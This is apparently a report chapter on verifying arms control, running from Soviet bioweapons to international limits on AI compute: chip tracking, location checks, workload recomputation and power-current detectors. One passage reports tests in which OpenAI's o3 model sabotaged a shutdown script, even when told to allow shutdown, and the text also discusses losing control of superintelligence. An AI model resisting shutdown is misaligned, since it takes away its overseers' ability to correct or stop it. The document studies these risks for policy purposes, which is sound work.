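The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but Pasechnik had told them what to look for. Without his information, they would have had only suspicious facts, each with an innocent explanation.

A return visit to American sites worked better. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly running its own programme. In December 1991 he toured the sites with a Soviet delegation, found the old weapons facilities abandoned or converted, and concluded that the programme had ended. He moved to the United States the next year and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account.

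President Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet violation in 1992, and Russia agreed on further visits with Britain and the United States. Foreign inspectors visited several civilian sites before the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s, but they never entered the main military laboratories. Russian officials later resumed denying that there had been an offensive programme.

Routine declarations and visits would probably have made Biopreparat harder to run, because such a large organisation would have had to explain its spare capacity every year. They would have been much less useful against a programme small enough to fit inside one real vaccine plant.

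### Two measures of dual-use technology

States have limited many military technologies, even though nearly all military technologies have civilian counterparts. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two measures to try to explain why states have limited some and not others.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on whether the two look different, come from different production processes, and are deployed differently, and on how fast one can become the other. When distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring.

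*Integration* is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the civilian economy. When integration is high, inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others, so closer monitoring harms the inspected state more.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a vehicle for weapons, in the modern era. They checked their list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 and arrived at 24 technologies. They counted five twice because those technologies changed so much over time, for a total of 29 episodes. For each episode, they scored both measures as high or low and used case studies to see what agreements states had reached, or why talks had failed.

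| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring (2 episodes) | Uranium enrichment: agreements with close inspection of a narrow activity (6 episodes) |
| **Many uses** | Battleships: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections (16 episodes) | Biotechnology since 1953: almost no agreements, and none with verification (5 episodes) |

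Battleships carried heavy guns and armour that no merchant ship had, which helped the interwar powers do without inspectors. An enrichment plant can use the same machines to make fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside. They learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials considered such inspections in 1967, they worried that the Soviet Union would steal industrial secrets. They did not mention any wider military danger, and thought inspections might reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

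Missiles became easier to limit once they differed from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme and the Soviet missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 space rockets had grown larger and missiles had moved into silos, so analysts could tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman had credited satellites with the success of SALT I after the 1964 freeze failed. The new explanation complements theirs, since photographs are of limited use if both kinds of rocket look alike.

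Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons over time. Early ones did a few specialised jobs, and the superpowers agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to include the American space shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but could not work out how to prove it. In 1984, the Reagan administration reported that inspections would create an unacceptable risk of disclosing sensitive information. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, although the same two governments signed SALT II and the INF Treaty during those years.

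Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone". They judge that 23 of their 29 episodes strongly support the theory, five are neutral, and one, modern biotechnology, supports it only moderately because a convention exists. They made these judgements themselves, knowing how each case had turned out.

Their treatment of chemistry is less convincing. It has the same scores as modern biotechnology, because both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they place biotechnology in the dead zone and chemistry among the cases where inspections are workable. The outcomes do differ in that way, but the two measures do not explain why. The difference probably comes from how the weapons are made. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of identifiable ingredients that inspectors can count, while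 a biological arsenal does not require such quantities and leaves inspectors very little to count.

### Finding something to count

Negotiators should therefore ask, for any new technology, whether they can replace the forbidden purpose with a proxy that inspectors can count and that a violator would find hard to do without. They also need to know which violations the proxy would miss.

| Purpose to rule out | Countable proxy | What slips through |
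|---|---|---|
| Making nuclear bombs | Quantity and enrichment level of uranium | Secret plants; highly enriched fuel for submarines |
| Chemical warfare | Tonnes of listed chemicals | New agents; chlorine; small amounts |
| Biological warfare | Perhaps the volume of fermentation tanks | Small programmes; ordinary plants that switch production |

Enrichment is the best proxy of the three. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, so few civilian users have reason to approach the level needed for a bomb. Tank volume is a much worse proxy, because breweries and antibiotic factories have larger tanks than a weapons programme would need. A threshold low enough to cover a weapons plant would also cover many breweries, which inspectors would then have to check.

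Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, because its purpose would be hidden in software that states will not want to reveal. However, their data exclude components such as microprocessors, and so do not settle whether states could limit the chips that AI runs on.

Where no proxy works, one proposal is to limit what states do instead of what they have. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Investigators can often establish that an attack took place even if they could never have identified the weapon in the laboratory, but only after the damage has been done. In August, CBW Events reported that individual delegates in Geneva were wondering whether a different forum might do more to control biological weapons. CBW Events itself suggested turning to the 1925 protocol if the current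 negotiations fail.

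## Limits on AI computing power and the search for undeclared chips

Inspecting an AI model, like inspecting a flask of anthrax, does not reveal how it will be used. One person may use the model to design a vaccine and another may use the same model to plan a cyberattack. Most proposals for international limits on AI therefore count the hardware and computation that developers need to make a model.

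*AI compute* means both the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the number of calculations they perform. A *training run* is the long computation that produces or improves a model. A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation above which a training run or a facility falls under a rule. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express a stock of them in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total computing speed.

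An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40 per cent of that speed. For a run of 10^26 operations, 10,000 chips would need:

10^26 / (10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^8 / 10 seconds ≈ 290 days

With 100,000 chips, the same run would take about 29 days. Even the smaller group draws about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, so outsiders have some chance of noticing a large training run.

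The chips also come from very few makers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count output at these few companies, while inspectors of biological laboratories have no comparable option.

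Compute is only a proxy for how dangerous an AI model will be. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that the size of a training run is only sometimes a guide to that danger. They expect that agreements may eventually have to cover what developers do with a model after the main training run.

### What a cheat could win

Fifty hidden warheads would give a superpower little advantage under a limit of 1,550, but a secret AI system far more capable than anyone else's might give it much more. In the earlier worked example, no amount of monitoring could deter a state from cheating if it valued the forbidden weapon at 9 out of a total prize of 10. Some people think *superintelligence*, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, would be worth the whole prize because it might let its owner disarm a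 rival's nuclear forces.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, conclude that the United States should not sign any AI arms control agreement. They state that "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China would gain by slowing everyone else down because it is behind in AI models and hardware. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, and to develop its own AI as fast as it can.

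*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments know this, and argues that racing to build it would then be self-defeating. A rival that learned of the project would have reason to attack it before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its owner just as much if the owner lost control of it. Even a controllable system would give the few people in charge of it the means to take over their own country.

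With their illustrative numbers, the race is Jervis's Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In the earlier formula, L / (L + G), this makes L 1 and G 8. A government should therefore hold back if it is more than 11 per cent sure that its rival will too. Fairly poor verification could provide that much confidence.

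The result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to winning alone. A government that valued it at 9.5 would have to be 67 per cent sure that its rival would not race before holding back itself, and one that valued it above 10 would race however sure it was. Katzke and Futerman give a case in which racing looks rational. An American government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Verification that reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

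So the two pairs disagree first about what the winner would get. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge the danger of losing control. They cite tests in which, in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in seven of 100 runs when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. But unlike Katzke and Futerman, Dodge and Hochberg don't count this danger as a reason to slow down.

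They also disagree about China's aims. The trust dilemma assumes that governments put survival first, whereas Dodge and Hochberg see a government determined to overturn an American-led order. Rosato would say that neither pair can be confident. Even an ambitious government has reason to avoid a race that might destroy it, so the disagreement matters less than it seems to, unless that government thinks the risk of destruction is small. Inspectors cannot observe whether a leader believes AI can be controlled.

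Their remaining dispute is about what outsiders can see. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as something that governments can count and cap. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the passage containing this phrase.) Katzke and Futerman, who borrow Vaynman and Volpe's two measures of dual-use technology, agree about AI in general. They make an exception for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and no economy yet depends on it. They add in a footnote that the exception would weaken if developers learned to train such systems with much less compute or across many separate sites.

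Dodge and Hochberg prefer denying chips to China, but this policy also requires some counting, because a government has to know where its chips go. They acknowledge that some chips get past the present controls. Denial is still easier than a treaty in one respect, because it covers only chips that the United States and its allies make, while a treaty would also have to cover chips that China makes for itself.

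### Following new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They treat the first as solvable because inspectors could insist on cutting power to the whole building if checks on a site's workloads left too much doubt.

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could also track new chips by following each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and halting production at any factory whose chips they could not follow. Secret factories are not yet a serious worry, since plants that make frontier chips are too large and complicated to build covertly. However, Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not commercial or legal obstacles, and they do not work out how the United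 States and China would check each other's enforcement.

American export controls give some idea of how hard this is in practice. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. An Nvidia spokesperson played down the problem, putting the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of one per cent (The Vanguard USA, *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, 2026). The two figures may both be right, because courts hear only the cases that investigators solve. Even half of one per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide would be about 100,000 chips, enough for the 29-day run above.

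Several governments and companies tightened their rules in the autumn of 2026. An American rule that took effect on 19 November covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Suppliers of advanced chips to a data centre now need a licence if they know the data centre will provide companies based in China, or in certain other countries, with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take nearly 13 months to complete a run of 10^25 operations.

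Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between two sites. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Exporters are supposed to keep records of who owns the data centre's customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

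The rule depends on that paperwork, and ownership can be hard to establish. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* describes two U.S.-based buyers controlled by Chinese-owned firms. Nvidia's filings would count a sale to such a company as American.

### Asking a chip where it is

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters of advanced chips carry out location or inventory checks after delivery abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Two companion bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and further restrict exports of chipmaking machines. As of early December, none of the three bills was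 law.

One method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of signals. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes it, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than:

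distance = 200 km × (round-trip delay in milliseconds) / 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be near a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts it within 500 kilometres of the server. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the method may produce false alarms but should not wrongly clear a chip that answers for itself. The main weakness, as Scher and Thiergart point out, is that someone who extracted the secret key that proves the chip's identity could have another device answer in its place.

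In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could track its chips, according to Foster. They put nothing in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. That makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, although 100,000 is a small part of the world's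 stock, and the software's users have agreed to run it.

Under the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March, the Commerce Department could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of this method. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a buyer who knows the date can prepare. New START's short-notice rules dealt with the same problem.

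Building location checks into chips also involves a trade-off between transparency and security. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that these checks could give attackers a way into the systems that depend on the chips. An American company can ask Nvidia what the mechanism does, but a Chinese ministry would have more trouble believing the answer. A treaty would therefore probably need either a device that both sides had helped to design or inspectors who counted the chips.

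Scher and Thiergart think governments could start counting chips immediately if they gave inspectors access. The inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure no one removed any. Undeclared chips would need a different approach.

### The chips nobody has declared

If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for undeclared ones only once, when the agreement began, but that search would still be large. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China in general and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Epoch AI's figures, think further work could trace many of these 4.5 million chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

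Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips, or roughly three million. Epoch AI searched public sources for big, visible sites, so an intelligence service or an inspector with a company's records should do far better. But governments would need very accurate accounts, because accounting for 99.9 per cent of the 20.2 million chips would still leave about 20,000 missing, twice the number in the 290-day example.

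Estimates for China are especially uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. The owners of those chips already have reasons not to disclose them, so a Chinese declaration could be incomplete even if the government meant to be honest.

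A finished model can sometimes provide evidence of which chips were used to train it. In November 2026 independent researchers examined several Chinese models whose makers had published the *weights*, the numbers that a training run produces. They found patterns that matched the way Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips divide up the work of setting the initial weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, the patterns do not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, since Chinese companies could rent such chips abroad. The method also would not work against a government that trained a forbidden model and kept the weights secret.

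People who work at an undeclared site may be better sources. New Kerala (2026) reported that the US Senate passed a bill in May to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, though it still needed a vote in the House. But a small site has fewer employees who could talk.

### How small a data centre can hide

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is the main visible sign of a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents might fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, yet need cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers is therefore worth examining more closely.

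Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts. Much of their evidence is one test, in which software searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold. They also warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

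The table uses their descriptions of three sizes of site. Its last three columns apply the earlier calculation to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, and show how the results change if developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth or a hundredth of the computation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Training time today | With a tenth of the computation | With a hundredth |
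|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Towers or large water-cooled plant | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like a hospital's | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Today a government that wanted to train a prohibited AI model within a year would need a site that satellites can probably find. If more efficient methods cut the number of operations needed to a tenth, it could train the same model in the same time at a site that looks like a hospital from above. A legal limit of 10^26 operations would then no longer cover that model, and negotiators would have to lower the limit to 10^25.

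Nobody can say exactly when that will happen. If efficiency tripled every year, a tenfold gain would take just over two years. Better chips add to the problem because they do the same work with less power and in less space.

Electricity records also become less useful as the data centres being sought get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A screening method that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent sites would produce at most about 66 false alarms among data centres above 10 megawatts, but up to 1,500 among those above 0.1 megawatts. These figures exclude cold stores, telephone exchanges and supermarkets, which also draw power day and night.

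This is why finding hidden chips fails before the other two tasks. Whether the threshold is high or low, inspectors can watch each chip at a monitored site and count a factory's output just as easily. Only the search for unknown sites depends on how large the sites are. Covert chip factories would become easier to build as the necessary chips became simpler, but they would still be larger than the data centres that searchers were already missing.

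All this assumes that the owner does not try to hide. If it does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A state could also spread a training run over several small sites. Scher and Thiergart expect such distributed training to advance, which is one reason they would rather track chips than search for buildings. But each additional site is another that could be discovered. If each of ten sites had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one would be discovered is about 40 per cent.

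### Choosing a threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set a limit on training runs. The limits range from 10^24 operations, in a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues, to 10^27 in two others. A training run on 10,000 chips would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years.

Three of the proposals also set a threshold of computing power above which a site must be monitored or licensed. The thresholds equal 16, about 100 and about 1,000 H100s. All three are far below what satellites can reliably detect, so these agreements would have to rely on chip registers, company records and informants. The American rule on rented chips uses roughly this approach with a threshold of 750 H100s, but it applies to businesses that want to keep buying from Nvidia. A government running a secret project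 would have less to lose by keeping false records.

A higher threshold would be easier to enforce but would let more dangerous work through. The choice of threshold also depends on what the agreement allows other states to do. Under a complete ban on large training runs, a state with 20,000 hidden chips might be the only one training a more capable model. If states could continue large runs at monitored sites, those chips would add little to the computing power their owner could use openly, and might not be worth the risk of discovery. Allowing monitored runs would help governments that mainly fear falling behind much more than those that fear any sufficiently powerful system could escape control, wherever it is trained.

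The size of the hidden stock also depends on when tracking begins, since chips made after that date can be registered as they leave the factory. If the world's stock doubled every year, chips made before the agreement would make up only an eighth of the total after three years, but a tenfold gain in efficiency over the same period would let each of them do ten times as much work. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West will control the supply chain for another five to ten years. After that, China may make so many advanced chips that a complete register would require its help.

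## Checking what declared chips are used for

Once a government has declared a data centre, inspectors can count the chips inside and make sure nobody removes any, but they do not know what the chips are doing. A site used to train a banned model has the same chips, cooling equipment and power lines as one used to answer customers' questions or do secret work for the state. The sites differ in their code and data, which the owners have the most reason to hide.

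*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates physical inspection as something governments could use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors will not know what the chips did between visits unless something recorded it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to record the *workload*, the computation that a set of chips is carrying out, and to check the record without exposing the model.

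Inspectors do not have to identify every workload. Scher and Thiergart describe *compute accounting*, in which the owner keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the entries, and the owner then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a banned run. If a tenth of the chip time at a site with 100,000 chips is unexplained, that is equivalent to 10,000 chips running full-time, which could finish the earlier example run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. To rule out such a run within a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 92 per cent of the chip time.

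### Recomputing part of a training run

Many later proposals build on a design by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. It relies on the fact that a model's weights at any moment are almost entirely determined by their starting values, the training data and the settings of the run. If inspectors hold a fragment of the weights from a random moment, the owner has to explain how the fragment came about. The design works roughly as follows:

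1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, software built into the chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The software also computes a *hash* of the copy, a short string of digits that works as a fingerprint. Anyone with the copy can recompute the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the copy.
2. The owner keeps the copy, along with a transcript of the run. This contains the data in order, the settings, and full sets of weights saved at intervals.
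3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to supply a matching transcript. It does this inside a small computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside.
5. The cluster picks a few intervals, repeats the training steps in each, and checks that the result is close to the weights saved at the end. The match is rarely exact, because the hardware introduces small random differences.
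6. Programs in the cluster check whether the run broke a rule, for instance by using too much computation or forbidden data, and report only the answer.

Inspectors need to examine only a small share of a site's chips. Suppose a banned run has passed the limit and continues for another 30 days on 10,000 of a site's 100,000 chips. Each chip in the run then has a 95 per cent chance (1 − e^−3) of holding at least one incriminating hash. A randomly chosen chip at the site therefore has a 9.5 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.95) of exposing the run, and inspectors who examine 24 chips have a 90 per cent chance of catching it. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, they need to examine 242 for the same chance.

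Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the roughly 280 the IAEA had in 2021. For the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, if all were that fast, the same calculation gives about 470 inspectors, which is still a small agency.

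The design assumes that nobody can switch off a chip's logging software without leaving visible damage. Many chips already in use lack the features this requires, and a government could collude with a chipmaker to build in a way around them. The trusted cluster is another problem, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

The hardest part is detecting a forged transcript. An owner that has done a banned run can try to invent an innocent history that ends with the same weights. It could claim that the fragment is just random starting values and that no training took place. Shavit would prevent this by making owners take their starting values from a known generator. But researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the recomputation test, and a government might spend more on the forgery than it spent on the run. Shavit presented the design as a set of problems to solve, and two years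 later other researchers still listed detecting forged code and data as an open problem.

### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

A second design monitors a data centre's cables rather than its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a box that sits where the cables meet the outside world and hashes all the content that passes in either direction. The owner keeps the content, and the box sends only the hashes to the inspectors, who time-stamp them.

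Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes. The owner takes the content behind each one to a secure facility, reruns the declared work and shows that it produces the same output. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives the inspectors a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

A cheat could still hide messages in details that the hashes do not cover, such as the time between packets or the arbitrary numbers in their address labels. The box therefore sends packets on a fixed schedule and replaces the arbitrary numbers with random ones. If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the box combines the two.

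Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter on the optical fibre gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the owner can confirm that they receive only hashes. The inspectors could still try to guess a model's short outputs by hashing likely phrases and looking for a match, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens (words or parts of words).

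The owner of a site with 100,000 chips would have to store at most about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

This method can show that the output leaving a site came from declared work, but not that the chips did nothing else. Rerunning a model does not always give exactly the same output, so inspectors have to tolerate some variation, and a cheat could hide information in it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 200,000 busy chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think developers could prevent most of this leakage by making the models' output exactly repeatable.

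Even then, the owner could fake hardware failures and encode a message in their timing, though only at about 1,000 bits a day. A page of plain text would take about three weeks. A government could not extract a secret model at that speed, but it could extract a short answer from one, such as a flaw the model had found in a rival's software. The design also assumes that no data leaves the building any other way, whether by radio, through the power lines or on a device that someone carries out. Cankaya and colleagues had not built the box when they published the design, but they expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

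### Measuring the chips

Inspectors can also monitor what a chip does from the outside. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, which consisted of a model answering requests and the chip sitting idle. The detector was meant to flag anything else, including kinds of work it had never seen.

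The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. In a longer test, he inserted short bursts of training between periods of permitted work. The detector caught all 188 bursts that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

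The detector gave only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, most of it idle time, which is too little data for a reliable rate. But if that rate held for 10,000 chips with a probe each, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, and that work may not involve AI. The detector was in alarm almost all the time when the chip did ordinary calculations unrelated to AI.

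The method depends on a reference recording that contains no hidden training, but the chip's owner controls what the chip does while inspectors make the recording. Kimpson set the alarm level so that 5 per cent of the reference recording would exceed it. If 5 per cent of that recording is secretly training, the level rises into the range of scores that training produces. In his test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recording was enough to make the detector miss the best-hidden run. Inspectors would have had no warning from false alarms, because the detector raised none on permitted work. Testing the detector with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem either, because it still caught that.

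Kimpson used a small model on a single chip, and his disguises did not adapt to the detector. He also describes two other tests from 2026 that used detectors trained on examples of both training and permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from a chip's current with 97 per cent accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent with readings from nine types of chip. But when each pair diluted a light form of training that changes only a small part of a model, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent in the first study and 43 per cent in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their rate to 98 per cent with an additional test.

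Scher and Thiergart suggest making large training runs impractical instead of detecting them. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but limit data moving in and out of the group to a very low rate. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code, but inspectors would have to be able to check the cables.

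### Six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, arrange the possible methods into six layers.

| Layer | What it can show | What it assumes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which model, code and data a chip used | Neither the owner nor the chipmaker has tampered with them | Features exist but are probably hackable |
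| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The taps cover every link | Needs development |
| Sensors, with partial recomputation | Whether declared work explains the activity measured | Honest reference data and a trusted cluster | Small tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows | Somebody knows and dares to report it | Could start soon |
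| Interviews with staff | The same, if their accounts conflict | Not everyone can lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Anything that leaves a trace | The agency finds it and others believe it | Already in use |

The first layer relies on features that restrict a chip to approved system software, or that let two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The UK's AI Security Institute piloted the second kind with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, to test a model's safety confidentially. Those parties wanted the test to work, but rival governments would have the same doubts about the chipmaker as they would with built-in location checks.

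Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no undeclared chips exist. A government that wants to cheat will do so in whichever way inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration or hidden work at a known site 90 per cent of the time, but a secret site only 20 per cent of the time, the chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20 per cent, and better sensors at declared sites would not raise it.

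Each layer is meant to be able to do all four tasks by itself, so that one can make up for another's failure. For example, an owner might corrupt a reference recording without setting off any alarm, but a technician who had to start the secret training could report it. Taps at the edge of a site cannot detect a secret computation that stays inside, but a current probe might. A back door in the chipmaker's logging software would not affect the probe, because the probe does not rely on the chip's logs.

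The layers are less independent than this suggests when a state is cheating, because the same security service could tamper with sensors, coach staff before interviews and threaten anyone who talks. Baker and colleagues, whose paper has not been formally peer reviewed, expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

For now, verification would depend heavily on people reporting violations. If 200 employees know about a violation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. If only 20 know, the chance is 18 per cent. Reports may also come too late. Vladimir Pasechnik defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme about 15 years after Biopreparat began, but a secret training run might last only a few months.

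### What a limit on training misses

Even if inspectors knew everything about every large training run, they would not fully know what a country's AI can do. One gap comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and the developer adjusts it according to how well the attempts turn out. A rule can count this computation towards the limit, but inspectors will find it harder to check. Shavit wanted owners to hash their training data before a run begins, to make forgery difficult, but in reinforcement learning the model often produces that data during the run.

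Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is the model generating text, as it does for customers. None of Kimpson's recordings included reinforcement learning, so his results do not show whether a current probe could distinguish it from permitted work. Limiting communication between groups of chips might not prevent reinforcement learning, since the groups could generate attempts and send them as text to a smaller cluster that adjusts the model.

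A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. Daley points out that this can add new abilities without another training run. Governments could extend the rules to cover running models as well as training them. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors would have to watch many small sites that they could ignore if the rules limited only training.

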